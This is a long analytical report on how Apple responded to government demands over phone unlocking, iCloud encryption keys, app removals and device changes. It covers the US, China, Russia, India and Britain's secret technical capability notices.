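Orenstein, not Apple, first questioned the order. In October 2015 Apple had told agents, as it usually did, that it would unlock the phone if a court ordered it to, and had helped draft the order. Orenstein declined to sign it without hearing from Apple. He asked whether the work was feasible and burdensome, and Apple's first reply addressed only that. Apple argued that the All Writs Act gave him no power to order the unlocking only after he asked again.

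Apple then used that argument widely. By February 2016 it had listed nine further requests covering twelve devices, and it had objected in every case where it had received an order. Orenstein counted a dozen disputes pending across the country.

He decided that an order under the Act must be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", and that this one was not. Congress had passed a law in 1994 requiring telephone carriers to make their networks open to wiretaps, and had since considered extending such duties to companies like Apple but had not done so. In his view, a court could not use a general statute to create a power that Congress had chosen not to grant.

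Orenstein added that he would have refused even if the Act had applied. The government's main precedent was a 1977 Supreme Court decision that made a telephone company help install a pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials. That company was a regulated utility, owned the lines the suspects were using, and already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud. Apple no longer owned Feng's phone and did not bypass customers' passcodes as part of its ordinary business.

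A vendor that has built a control and already runs the function a government wants, as BT did with its Cleanfeed filter, looks more like the telephone company and less like Apple. Government lawyers recognized this distinction when they assured Orenstein that they were not asking Apple to develop a capability it lacked. He noted that their colleagues were asking Apple to do exactly that in California.

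Orenstein also looked for a limit to the government's theory. He asked whether a court could use the Act to force a drug company that objected to the death penalty to supply execution drugs. Government lawyers had no ready answer at the hearing and later wrote only that it would depend on the facts.

The government also had not proved that it needed Apple's help. In another Brooklyn case a few months earlier, prosecutors had told the court Homeland Security had technology for overriding an iPhone's passcode. They now said that using it on Feng's phone might destroy the data. Orenstein found their statements too contradictory to rely on.

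The government appealed to a district judge on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. In April it dropped the request because someone had given investigators the passcode. In both the Brooklyn and San Bernardino cases, the government got into the phone without Apple's help before a higher court could rule. One magistrate judge had ordered Apple to help and another had refused to, and neither decision binds other courts. No appeals court decided whether the Act lets a judge compel a vendor to unlock a device, or to write software that weakens it.

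### Pensacola and the encrypted backups

Apple and the US government clashed again after a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019. In January 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, publicly called on Apple to help open the gunman's two iPhones. Apple replied that it had quickly handed over what it held, including backups from his iCloud account, and it again declined to build a way around the encryption. The Justice Department did not take Apple to court this time. In May the FBI opened the phones without Apple's help, and Barr complained that investigators had lost months.

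Apple could supply backups in both cases because it held the keys to them. A backup contains much of what is on the phone, so an owner who used iCloud Backup lost a good part of the protection that iOS 8 had added. Apple had planned to close this gap. Eight days after Barr's appeal, Menn (2020), drawing on six sources, reported for Reuters in *Apple dropped plan for encrypting backups after FBI complained* that the company had abandoned the plan about two years earlier.

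According to extracts in Schneier on Security's *Apple Abandoned Plans for Encrypted iCloud Backup after FBI Complained* (2020), Apple planned to give up its key to iCloud backups, mainly to protect them from hackers. FBI officials objected in private that this would deny them their most effective way of getting evidence against iPhone users. By the time the two sides discussed phone security the following year, Apple had dropped the plan.

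Reuters could not establish the reason. One plausible, innocent explanation is that Apple can't recover a backup if the customer holds the only keys and loses them. But the case shows how a vendor could give in to a government without breaking any promise. Apple had not announced the feature, so customers learned of the decision only because people talked to a reporter two years later. Even a perfect audit of every iPhone would not have revealed the decision, because nothing on the phones had changed.

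In December 2022 Apple reversed course and launched Advanced Data Protection (ADP), a setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data, including backups, so that only the user holds the keys. Apple announced ADP on the day it confirmed the end of its photo-scanning plan, and offered the setting to American customers first. The FBI said it was deeply concerned, but there is no public sign that the US government tried to block the launch or later demanded access to data encrypted under ADP. Britain demanded such access in a secret order in January 2025.

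ADP is good evidence that the FBI had no lasting veto over Apple's designs. But its privacy benefit is limited because customers have to turn it on. Apple can still read the backups of those who don't, and give them to investigators with a warrant.

### The removal of ICEBlock

In October 2025 the Trump administration demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an iPhone app that let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents and warned users nearby. Apple could comply without any new engineering. The Justice Department argued that the app put agents at risk of assault. Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan (2025) reported that Apple and Google blocked downloads of such apps within hours of the demand.

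Apple said it removed the ICE-tracking apps because of information from law enforcement about "safety risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department's Urging* (2025). Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) called the removal a rare case of apps coming down because of a US federal demand. Google said the Justice Department had not approached it before it acted.

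Apple also removed Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE operations. Its creator, Mark Hodges, says it does not show agents' locations in real time and that his company checks videos before publishing them. Apple told him the app broke a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" and rejected his appeal. The stated concern about agents' safety applies much more to a live map than to an archive, so the removals seem to have spread beyond their original justification.

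Hodges and the organiser of a Facebook group sued the officials in February 2026, and neither Apple nor Facebook was a party (Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for 'Coercing' the Suppression of ICE Videos*). In April Judge Jorge Alonso held that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing the two companies (extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block*, 2026). He called the officials' statements "thinly veiled threats".

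The government settled in November 2026 and accepted a permanent injunction against such pressure, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). An app developer and a Facebook user thus won a legal argument that Apple, with far more money and lawyers, had not tried to make. At the time of the settlement, Eyes Up was available on its website and in Google's store. ICEBlock's makers have a separate suit.

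Removing an app from the App Store is not a device-level control. Apple did not search anyone's phone or change the iPhone's system software, and it had never promised to refuse such requests. The comparison is still useful because American iPhone owners have no other ordinary way to install an app, and because Apple already had the power to remove apps from the store.

### Two readings of Apple's record

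On a generous reading, Apple will fight its own government even when doing so hurts its interests. It did so in 2016 over a terrorist's phone, even though a Pew Research Center poll that February found that 51 percent of Americans wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 38 percent did not. It also objected to orders in drug cases that brought it no publicity, and it eventually launched Advanced Data Protection (ADP) over the FBI's objections.

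A more sceptical reading is that Apple fought when it could do so in open court, when privacy helped sell phones, and when the government wanted something Apple had not yet built. Comparing the requests can test this reading.

| Request | Could Apple already do it? | Form of the request | Apple's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked phones, before October 2015 | Yes | Court orders | Unlocked phones in at least 70 cases |
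| Feng's phone, 2015–16 | Yes | Application in open court; judge invited objections | Opposed it |
| Farook's phone, 2016 | No | Public court order | Opposed it |
| Keeping backups readable, about 2018 | Yes | Private objections | Dropped its encryption plan, reason unknown |
| Pensacola phones, 2020 | No | Public appeal, no order | Gave backups, declined to unlock |
| ICEBlock, 2025 | Yes | Demand without a court order | Removed it within hours |

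Feng's phone does not fit the sceptical reading neatly, because Apple could easily have unlocked it. Apple's ability to comply therefore did not determine whether it did. An open hearing before a doubtful judge seems to have influenced Apple more, but six requests are too few to separate these influences, and Apple's views may simply have changed after 2014.

Apple's commercial motive is a weaker reason for suspicion than it first appears. Government lawyers told Orenstein that Apple's objection was about public relations, not conscience. He thought it reflected both the company's commercial interests and its leaders' beliefs. A commercial motive can even reassure customers, because a vendor will want to keep a promise for as long as the promise earns it money.

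The generous reading is harder to support on the word "cost". Apple paid lawyers and took criticism, but no court fined it, and it lost no market. It also never defied a final order, and it told Orenstein that it would unlock Feng's phone if a court lawfully required it. In 2016, refusal meant contesting an order until a court decided, and both cases ended before Apple had to choose between obeying and paying a penalty. The sceptical reading fits the record better, provided it allows that Apple's beliefs may have been sincere.

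If Apple had released its photo check and American officials had then asked it to add images, Apple would have had almost nothing to build, and the officials might not have gone to a judge. The request would therefore have resembled the one about ICEBlock more than the San Bernardino order. The main difference from the ICEBlock case is that Apple had promised in writing to refuse demands to widen the photo check, but had made no such promise about its App Store.

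## Apple's concessions in China, compared with Russia and India

Since 2017, Apple has had to choose, at least implicitly, between complying with the Chinese government's demands and losing the Chinese market, a choice it never faced in its disputes with the US government. It has given way on most of the demands that have become public. But most of these concessions left the iPhone unchanged, so they are uneven evidence of what Apple would do if a government asked it to widen a control inside the phone.

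A store concession means that Apple stops offering an app in one country or sets new conditions for it. A cloud concession changes where Apple stores customers' data in the cloud or who can access it. A device concession changes what the phone's own software does and is the only type that can widen a device-level control.

| Year | Change in China | Type | Publicly known demand |
|---|---|---|---|
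| 2017 | Apple removes 674 VPN apps | Store | Request from the industry ministry |
| 2018 | iCloud data and keys move to China | Cloud | Data-storage law |
| 2019 | Apple removes HKmap.live | Store | Criticism in a party newspaper, complaints from Hong Kong police |
| 2019 | Apple hides the Taiwan flag on more phones | Device | None |
| 2022 | Apple limits AirDrop | Device | None |
| 2024 | Apple removes WhatsApp and other messaging apps | Store | Order from the internet regulator |
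| 2025 | Apple removes two gay dating apps | Store | Order from the internet regulator |
| 2026 | Apple adds a filing page for AI apps | Store | Rules on generative AI |

Neither Apple nor Beijing has acknowledged any demand behind the two device changes.

### What Apple stood to lose

Apple's sales in Greater China, which it defines to include Hong Kong and Taiwan, were about $45bn in the fiscal year to September 2017, a fifth of its total sales. They rose to $74bn in 2022 and fell to $64bn in 2025, when they made up about 15 percent of a total that had grown since 2017. When Apple removed the VPN apps, Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* wrote that its sales in the region had left it more exposed to Chinese pressure than almost any other American technology firm (quoted in MacDailyNews 2017).

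Apple's factories in China were probably a greater weakness than its sales there. In 2021 it assembled nearly all of its products in China, according to a *Times* extract in NextDraft's *Mac's Daddy*. If the government had stopped those factories, Apple could not have sold phones anywhere, so F, the cost of refusing, could have been far larger than the company's Chinese revenue. Beijing has not publicly threatened to do this, and a shutdown would have put a great many Chinese employees out of work. The *Columbia Journalism Review* quotes a writer who thinks China has nonetheless used its importance to Apple "as leverage to extract concessions everywhere".

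Apple has since moved some of this work. By Bloomberg's estimate, India assembled about one in five iPhones in the year to March 2025.

### The VPN apps

A virtual private network (VPN) app encrypts a phone's internet traffic and sends it through another server, often abroad, which lets people in China reach sites the state blocks. In July 2017 Apple removed most of the major VPN apps from its Chinese store at the request of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to 9to5Mac, Tim Cook said he would rather not have removed them but had to comply.

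Two US senators, Ted Cruz and Patrick Leahy, wrote to Cook that October to ask about censorship in the store. Apple replied that it had removed 674 VPN apps, a number the public might never have learned without the senators' questions. According to a document on the website of Senator Blackburn's office, Apple discloses almost nothing about removals, and some developers did not know their apps were unavailable in China until the people who wrote the document contacted them.

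In the same reply Apple argued that its presence in China encourages openness. In *About those 674 apps that Apple censored in China*, GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, praises Apple for giving the figure but rejects the argument. It says that Apple had used the same statement since formally entering the market in 2008, and that access to information had only worsened.

### Who holds the iCloud keys

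A Chinese cybersecurity law took effect in 2017, and Chinese rules required foreign companies to keep cloud customers' data in the country. In January 2018 Apple announced that a local company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), would take over iCloud operations for mainland accounts on 28 February. Apple had partnered with GCBD, a state-owned data firm, to invest $1bn in a data centre, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018). Photos, documents and backups came under GCBD's terms and conditions.

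Moving the files mattered less than who held the encryption keys, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018), by the cryptographer Matthew Green. When an iPhone makes a backup, it sends encrypted data to storage companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can't read it because Apple keeps the keys, ideally on servers in its own data centres. A Chinese company could also store the data without learning anything from it, provided that the keys stayed out of its reach. When he wrote, Green did not know whether Apple would keep them out of the company's reach.

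Apple also moved the keys needed to unlock the accounts. MacRumors (2018) reported on the day of the transfer that GCBD's servers would hold both the accounts and the keys. Until then, Apple had kept the keys in the United States, and Chinese police who wanted to read someone's backup needed help from the American legal system. After the move, they could use Chinese law to seek the keys from a Chinese company that stored them in China. MacRumors also reported that GCBD moved the data again that July, to a storage service run by the state-owned China Telecom.

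Apple told affected customers by email that it would not build a backdoor to their data, according to Reisinger (2018) in *Here’s When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data*. It also said that it, not its partner, would control the keys.

In May 2021 Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi, in *Censorship, surveillance and profits*, an investigation for the *New York Times*, challenged this account. They had internal Apple documents, new court filings, and interviews with 17 current and former employees and four security experts, according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position*. They found that Apple had largely given up control of its data centres in Guiyang and Inner Mongolia. Slashdot's *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* quotes the main details:

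- Chinese state employees physically managed the computers.
- Apple had dropped the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China would not allow it.
- The keys were in the same data centres as the information they protected.

Apple answered that it had never compromised the security of its users or their data, in China or anywhere else. It said it still controlled the keys and that its encryption in China was more advanced than in other countries. The *Times* had no proof that the Chinese government had bypassed Apple to read anyone's data.

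Much of this dispute is about what "control" means. Apple may well have been the only party with the right to use the keys, and its software may have enforced that, but the people with physical access to the hardware that stored them worked for the state. A well-designed key store can resist such people for a time, but Apple's customers could not judge how well this one would.

The Chinese state could also get user data more simply, by requesting it from Apple. Apple's own statistics, as summarised by the *Times*, show that it gave Chinese authorities no iCloud content in the three years before the cybersecurity law and challenged 42 requests. In the three years after, it provided content in nine cases and challenged three requests. Nine cases is a small number for a country of China's size, but none of them needed a backdoor, and Apple's denial did not cover them even if it was entirely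 true. Nvidia's promise about backdoors, made partly to satisfy Beijing, raises the same question about which kinds of access the word "backdoor" excludes.

The arrangement was a cloud concession that changed nothing on the phone, so an inspection of a Chinese iPhone would have shown the same encryption as before. It was also partly reversible. When Apple launched Advanced Data Protection (ADP), Craig Federighi told the *Wall Street Journal* that the setting would reach China too, which would make the location of Apple's servers matter much less for customers who turned it on.

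### Hong Kong and the Taiwan flag

HKmap.live let people in Hong Kong mark where police were during the 2019 protests. Apple first rejected the app, then approved it in early October. It removed the app within days, after *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the company for carrying it. Cook told staff that Apple had credible information from the Hong Kong police and from users that people were using the map to attack officers and to rob residents where no police were present. The developers said there was no evidence of this, and a Hong Kong legislator representing the technology sector also disputed it. Apple gave a very similar reason for removing ICEBlock in 2025.

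In autumn 2019 Apple also made a small change to the iPhone itself, removing the Taiwanese flag from the emoji keyboard of phones set to Hong Kong or Macau, although they could still display it. Phones set to mainland China already hid the emoji. In 2018 the security researcher Patrick Wardle had traced a crash to the code responsible, which read the phone's region setting and suppressed the flag if the setting was mainland China.

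This was an expansion, because Apple applied an existing control in more places. The harm is slight, since the control affected only one emoji, which an owner could get back by changing the region. Apple never explained the change, as John Gruber points out in Daring Fireball's *‘Everyone’ AirDrop Is Now Limited to Just 10 Minutes for iPhone Users* (2022).

### The AirDrop limit

AirDrop sends files directly between nearby Apple devices without using the internet, so the files never pass through the state's filters and there is no server to block. Feng reports in *Apple restricts AirDrop feature for China users in latest iOS update* that Hong Kong activists used it in 2019 to send strangers invitations to protests. In the autumn of 2022, people in mainland China used it to share images opposing the government.

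Until that November, an owner could choose to receive files from everyone, from contacts only, or from nobody, and the setting stayed in place until the owner changed it. On Chinese phones, iOS 16.1.1 made the "everyone" option revert to contacts only after ten minutes. As TechCentral points out, a stranger can therefore reach only people who have switched the option on within the past few minutes.

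The new rule is a minor nuisance for two friends exchanging photos, but it is close to a ban for someone handing out leaflets. A protester in an underground carriage used to be able to send a picture to every phone set to receive files from everyone. Now the recipients have to expect the picture and prepare for it, so a protest leaflet will mostly reach people who don't need it.

Apple said the change was meant to reduce unwanted file sharing, which is a real problem, since people have used AirDrop to send obscene pictures to strangers on trains. Cult of Mac's *Apple restricts AirDrop’s ‘Everyone’ visibility to 10 minutes in China* noted a Bloomberg report that Apple planned to extend the limit beyond China, and Apple did so a month later, in iOS 16.2.

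But spam does not explain why Apple made the change in China first, and Apple did not announce it. The journalist Wang Boyuan found it by testing. Pixel Envy's *iOS Updates Add Timeout for Receiving AirDrops From Everyone* relays his observations that the limit applied only to Chinese models of the iPhone and that Apple's notes mentioned only bug fixes and security updates. Gruber thought it obvious that the Communist Party had asked for the change. He is probably right, but no document or witness confirms it, and Apple can cite the later worldwide release in its defense.

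Of Apple's known concessions in China, this one comes closest to widening a device-level control. Apple used a signed system software update to restrict something that people had been able to do on phones they already owned. The change is better described as turning a setting that owners controlled for their own benefit into a restriction on them, first in one country and then in all of them, than as expanding an existing control. The phones still did not check content or report anything to anyone.

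The year before, Apple had said that every user in the world would get the same operating system, as one of the safeguards for its photo-scanning hash list. The episode also weakens that safeguard, because phones running the same version of iOS behaved differently depending on where Apple meant to sell them.

In June 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) went further and published draft rules for AirDrop and similar services. The rules would have required providers to report the spread of harmful information and to get users' consent before showing previews of incoming files. A Shanghai law professor quoted in Fortune (2023) said the core aim was to make every transmission traceable. Requiring phones to report their owners' transfers would have been a device-level control in the full sense, and far more serious than a timer.

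As in the San Bernardino case, the Chinese authorities also found a way to get the information they wanted without Apple's help. In January 2024 Beijing's justice bureau announced that a local forensic institute could recover a sender's phone number and email address from records on the receiving iPhone.

### Store removals since 2021

By 2021 Apple was blocking apps in China without waiting for government orders. *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (2021) describes a bureaucracy inside the company in which software and employees flagged and then blocked apps that managers feared might offend Chinese officials. A count of government demands would not include these removals. The *Times* found that tens of thousands of apps had disappeared from the Chinese store over several years. Many were games without the licence that China requires. Apple disputed the count, saying that developers had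 withdrawn some apps themselves.

In April 2024 Apple removed Meta's WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese App Store after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered it to, citing national security. Signal and Telegram disappeared from the store at the same time. All of these services were already unreachable in China without a VPN, so the removals mainly affected people who had one. In November 2025 Apple removed Blued and Finka, two dating apps for gay men, also on the CAC's orders.

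A year later, Apple built a compliance step into the store. According to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026), developers who offer generative AI in mainland China can now submit declarations through the site they use to publish their apps. Under such a system, apps are screened through paperwork before they are published, so none has to be removed later.

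### The defence from local law

Apple has defended nearly all of these concessions by saying that it must follow local law. In 2018 it told reporters that its values are the same everywhere but that it is subject to each country's laws. It said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying the data rules to iCloud, and that closing iCloud in China would have given customers a worse experience and less privacy and security, according to The Daily Star's *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*. Apple gave the same defence in 2021, but Axios' *Apple faces dilemma over Chinese censorship and surveillance* (2021) says that those laws give the government access to much user content and severely limit what people can say.

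Apple's claim about privacy depends on what customers would have done without iCloud. Moving to a Chinese backup service would have gained them no privacy, but backing up to a computer at home would have kept their data out of reach of any order to a cloud company. Apple was probably right about most of its customers, who would have chosen a convenient service, and wrong about the few who had the most to fear from such orders.

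Gruber offers a harsher version of the same defence, writing that Apple can either comply or leave China, and that defiance is not an option for long. But Apple can also withhold a feature. In 2021 it decided not to offer Private Relay, which hides a customer's browsing from network operators, in China and several other countries. Customers there went without that protection, but the decision gave their governments no new power over their phones. Withholding a feature does not help, however, when a government demands that the vendor add something.

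A company that follows local law everywhere cannot keep a promise to refuse a government demand once that demand becomes law. When Apple made its 2021 promise about the hash list, it did not say which policy would take priority if the two conflicted. Apple has resisted legal requirements in both Russia and India, which is some evidence that it might put the promise first.

### Russia before and after Apple stopped selling

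A 2019 Russian law, which took effect in April 2021, required manufacturers to preinstall Russian apps on phones, computers and smart televisions. Apple bargained, and as a result, owners setting up a new iPhone in Russia were shown a list of government-approved apps that they could decline.

This was a public concession on the device itself, since Apple altered the iPhone's setup process for a single state. The change was fairly harmless because owners still had a choice, but the state could have tried to remove that choice with a later order.

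Apple conceded more to Russia on the App Store. On the first day of the September 2021 parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app from opposition leader Alexei Navalny's movement that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's candidate. The authorities had threatened both companies with penalties and, according to press reports, Google's local employees with prosecution.

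Apple stopped selling its products in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, though traders still import iPhones without its authorisation, according to Радіо Свобода's *РФ порушила справу проти Apple*. Apple has still complied with some Russian government demands since then. It paid an antitrust fine of 1.2bn roubles in January 2024, and that July it removed 25 VPN apps from its Russian store at the communications regulator's demand.

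Apple's relations with Russia broke down in 2026 over Max, a state-backed messaging app that by law must come preinstalled on every smartphone sold there. Instead of preinstalling Max, Apple removed it from the App Store in June. It also cut off notifications of new messages and calls for iPhone users who already had the app. According to The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026), Apple told BBC News Russian that it was complying with sanctions but did not say which ones. Russia's digital minister said the decision affected more than 20 million iPhone users.

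Later that month Apple also removed the apps of VK, Russia's largest social media company. VK said it had never been on any sanctions list. The Kremlin's spokesman called the removal "strange, to say the least" and said Moscow would ask Apple to explain before deciding whether to keep dealing with it (Xinhua's *Apple removes apps of Russian social media giant VK from App Store* (2026)).

The Federal Anti-Monopoly Service then ordered Apple to let Russian software come preinstalled. Mendes (2026), in *Russia threatens Apple with $52 million fine over alleged app discrimination*, described the order as the return of an old demand. Apple partly complied. From 27 July, a software update allowed a Russian search engine to be preinstalled, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *ФАС возбудила дело против Apple из-за неисполнения предупреждения*. Apple did nothing about Max or RuStore, the domestic app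 store, and the regulator opened a case in August.

The fine could reach 4bn roubles, or $49.6m, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens Antitrust Case Against Apple Over App Preinstallation Rules* (2026). Apple's sales in Greater China exceeded that amount every seven hours, on average, in 2025. Experts quoted in BFM.ru's *ФАС* saw no way for Russia to influence the company, since it no longer officially supplies devices there and does not negotiate with Russian agencies. Even small fines have become difficult to collect. In December 2026 bailiffs opened proceedings over 6m roubles of unpaid fines, about $72,000 (Петрова, *Принудительное взыскание с Apple 6 миллионов рублей штрафов начали в России*).

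### India's order to preload a state app

On 28 November 2025 India's telecoms department privately ordered phone makers to preload a government app, Sanchar Saathi, within 90 days. The app is for blocking stolen phones and reporting fraud. The order required makers to prevent owners from disabling it and to send it by software update to phones already in the supply chain.

Reuters revealed the order on 1 December. The next day, citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that Apple did not plan to comply and would tell the government that it follows no such mandate anywhere in the world because of the risks to privacy and security. The opposition Congress party called the order unconstitutional, and digital rights groups also objected. The telecoms minister said that owners could delete the app, which contradicted the order. On 3 December the government dropped the requirement, saying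 it was no longer needed because so many people were installing the app voluntarily.

Apple's reported position slightly overstated its record, given the setup screen in Russia, although an app that owners can decline is very different from one they can't disable. Apple never had to refuse formally, because the Indian government withdrew the order well before the deadline.

That same week, Reuters reported that the government was also considering a telecoms industry proposal to make phone manufacturers keep satellite-based location switched on, with no way for the owner to turn it off. Apple, Google and Samsung opposed it.

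India had more success with the App Store. In October 2026 Apple removed Bitchat, a messaging app promoted by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, from its Indian App Store. Bitchat relays messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth and needs no mobile data, phone number or central server (Pramanick, 2026, *BitChat Removed From India App Store*). Like AirDrop, it leaves a government with no intermediary company to block or question.

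The IT ministry acted under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets it block online content, and said the app contained material illegal in India, according to The New Indian Express' *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (2026). Apple told the developers that apps must obey the law wherever they are available, and referred them to the ministry for anything further. Apple also shut off test versions of the app in India (Prokerala's *Apple removes 'Bitchat' from 'India App Store' after MeitY order* (2026)). The public learned of the removal because Dorsey posted Apple's email.

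### Leverage, publicity or opposition at home

Three explanations might account for these results. Apple may yield to states that can hurt it, governments may back down when the public learns of a demand, or governments may back down only when their own citizens can punish them politically for it. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Demand | State's leverage | Public before Apple acted? | Opposition at home | Result |
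|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, iCloud keys, 2018 | Very high | Yes | Little possible | Apple complied |
| China, AirDrop, 2022 (demand presumed) | Very high | No | Protests, suppressed | Apple limited it |
| Russia, local apps, 2021 | Moderate | Yes | Weak | Apple offered apps that owners could decline |
| Russia, VPN apps, 2024 | Low | Little | Weak | Apple complied |
| Russia, Max and RuStore, 2026 | Low | Yes | Weak | Apple has not complied |
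| India, Sanchar Saathi, 2025 | High and rising | Yes, through a leak | Strong | Government withdrew |
| India, Bitchat, 2026 | High and rising | No | Had no time to form | Apple complied |

Publicity alone explains little about whether a company or government backs down. *Legal and Technical Implications of Chinese iCloud Operations* (Katalov, 2018) describes the media's reaction to the iCloud move as overwhelmingly negative, but neither Apple nor Beijing changed course. Russia's demand over Max has been public throughout, and the regulator has only pressed harder.

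The leverage each government has over Apple is a better explanation, because it fits the contrast between China, where Apple gave in on where its encryption keys are stored, and Russia in 2026, where Apple is ignoring an order that carries a fine. Sanctions weaken this comparison somewhat, since Apple may be complying with another government over Max rather than resisting Russia. Leverage also doesn't explain why Apple removed 25 VPN apps for Russia, which had very little left to threaten it with.

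Leverage does not explain the outcome in India, where Apple had a growing market, a fifth of its iPhone assembly and an antitrust case that could bring a very large fine. If leverage had decided the matter, Apple would have given way on Sanchar Saathi. Domestic opposition is a better explanation. The government faced an opposition party, a free press and angry phone owners, and it dropped the demand in two days. Apple's resistance may have helped, but the government would have faced the rest of the opposition even if Apple had said nothing.

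The type of demand matters at least as much as any of the three. India's power over Apple did not shrink between December 2025 and October 2026, yet Apple resisted putting a permanent app on every phone and removed Bitchat without publicly objecting. Russia got its way on VPN apps but later failed to do so on Max. Removing an app takes no engineering, affects one country, and does not undermine Apple's claims about the iPhone. An app that owners cannot disable would damage those claims everywhere, so L, the loss from being seen to comply, is much larger. This suggests that Apple resists demands to change the device more strongly than demands to remove apps from its store, except in China, where the AirDrop limit suggests that Apple will also change the device if the change is small and has an innocent explanation.

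Seven demands are too few to settle the question, and those that became public are unlikely to be typical. India, for example, sent its order to the phone makers privately. If nobody had shown it to Reuters, the opposition that defeated it would have started only after the app appeared on people's phones.

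## Britain's secret orders to Apple, 2025–2026

India's order to preload a state app became public because somebody leaked it to Reuters. British law forbids a company to reveal an equivalent order, called a technical capability notice (TCN), without the government's permission. A TCN requires the company to keep or build the ability to give the authorities data.

By all accounts, the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, gave Apple such a notice in January 2025. It concerned data protected by Advanced Data Protection (ADP), a setting that gives users the only keys to most of their iCloud data. Apple stopped offering ADP in Britain the following month. Neither the government nor Apple had confirmed the notice's existence before a tribunal did so in November 2026.

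### How a technical capability notice works

The power comes from section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the Home Secretary give a notice to a "relevant operator", a term that covers phone companies and many online services. The Home Secretary must first consult the company and must consider the notice necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, one of the serving or former senior judges who oversee British surveillance, must then approve the decision. The commissioner reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions as a court would review other government decisions, and does not decide the matter afresh.

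Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice obliges a company to develop and maintain the ability to help with warrants. That can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself has applied. The notice does not authorise surveillance of anyone, so the company must keep a usable key but has to use it only when a separate warrant requires it.

The Act also lets the government give notices to companies outside Britain and require them to act abroad, though Apple disputes how far this power extends. A company that objects can ask the Home Secretary for a review, which involves a Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner. As a last resort, it can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. Section 255(8) forbids the company from revealing the notice's existence or contents at any stage without permission.

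Parliament strengthened these powers in 2024. *Apple's battle with the UK surveillance state* (2025), an opinion piece in spiked, says technology firms must now tell the government before they introduce security features that might obstruct access, though this duty applies only to companies that the Home Secretary has ordered to give such notice. The piece also says the Home Secretary can block such features during a review. Even with its limits, the notice duty makes it harder for a company to resist surveillance through product design. FBI officials had to object informally when they heard of Apple's plan to encrypt backups, whereas British officials can demand advance notice of such a plan and delay it during a review.

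### The first notice and the withdrawal of ADP

The *Washington Post* first reported Britain's demand to Apple on 7 February 2025. According to the summary in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the newspaper said Britain had demanded a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material. The newspaper predicted that Apple would stop offering encrypted storage in Britain rather than break its promises to users, but said this would not satisfy the demand, which also covered users in other countries.

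Two weeks later, Apple stopped letting people in Britain switch on ADP if they had not already done so. According to KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026), Apple told customers that ten kinds of iCloud data, including backups, photos and notes, now had only standard protection, under which Apple holds keys. Another fifteen kinds remained end-to-end encrypted, and iMessage and FaceTime were unaffected. However, a standard iCloud backup includes a copy of the key to any messages the customer stores in iCloud.

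Apple could not switch ADP off for people who already used it because it did not have their keys. Apple said these users would eventually have to switch it off themselves to keep using iCloud. In November 2026, Keenan and Basri described ADP as unavailable to people who had not activated it in time, which suggests that earlier users still had it.

Apple also took the government to the tribunal. The government tried to keep the case secret, asking the judges to withhold the parties' names and then to leave the hearing off the public list. The judges refused the second request, calling a wholly secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step". The BBC and nine other media organisations wrote to the tribunal to argue for openness, as did five members of the US Congress. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty filed their own complaint about the notice power.

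On 7 April the tribunal ruled that it could publish the "bare details" of the case, namely that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over the power to issue TCNs. The judges had to accept the minister's view of the risk unless it was irrational or legally flawed. They rejected that view, but gave their reasons only in a private judgment. They also warned readers not to take the ruling as a sign that the press reports were accurate, and there was still no official confirmation that anyone had used the power against Apple.

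### American pressure and a narrower notice

American officials spoke more openly. Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that such a demand would clearly violate Americans' privacy. President Trump compared it to something "you hear about with China". Data-sharing rules between the two countries also forbade either to intentionally target the other's citizens, and the reported demand appeared to contradict them, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

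By July British officials were looking for a way out of the dispute. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) quotes an official who told the *Financial Times* that the vice-president was very annoyed and that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down." On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' encrypted data.

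Later that month the *Financial Times* reported on a tribunal filing that described a wider order than the first reports had suggested. The order, as described, applied to iCloud users worldwide and was apparently not limited to data under ADP. But the filing set out assumed facts, which a tribunal accepts for the sake of argument without deciding whether they are true. Keenan and Basri explain that the tribunal used the same method in cases about the British surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed, so that it could hear legal arguments in public without the government confirming anything.

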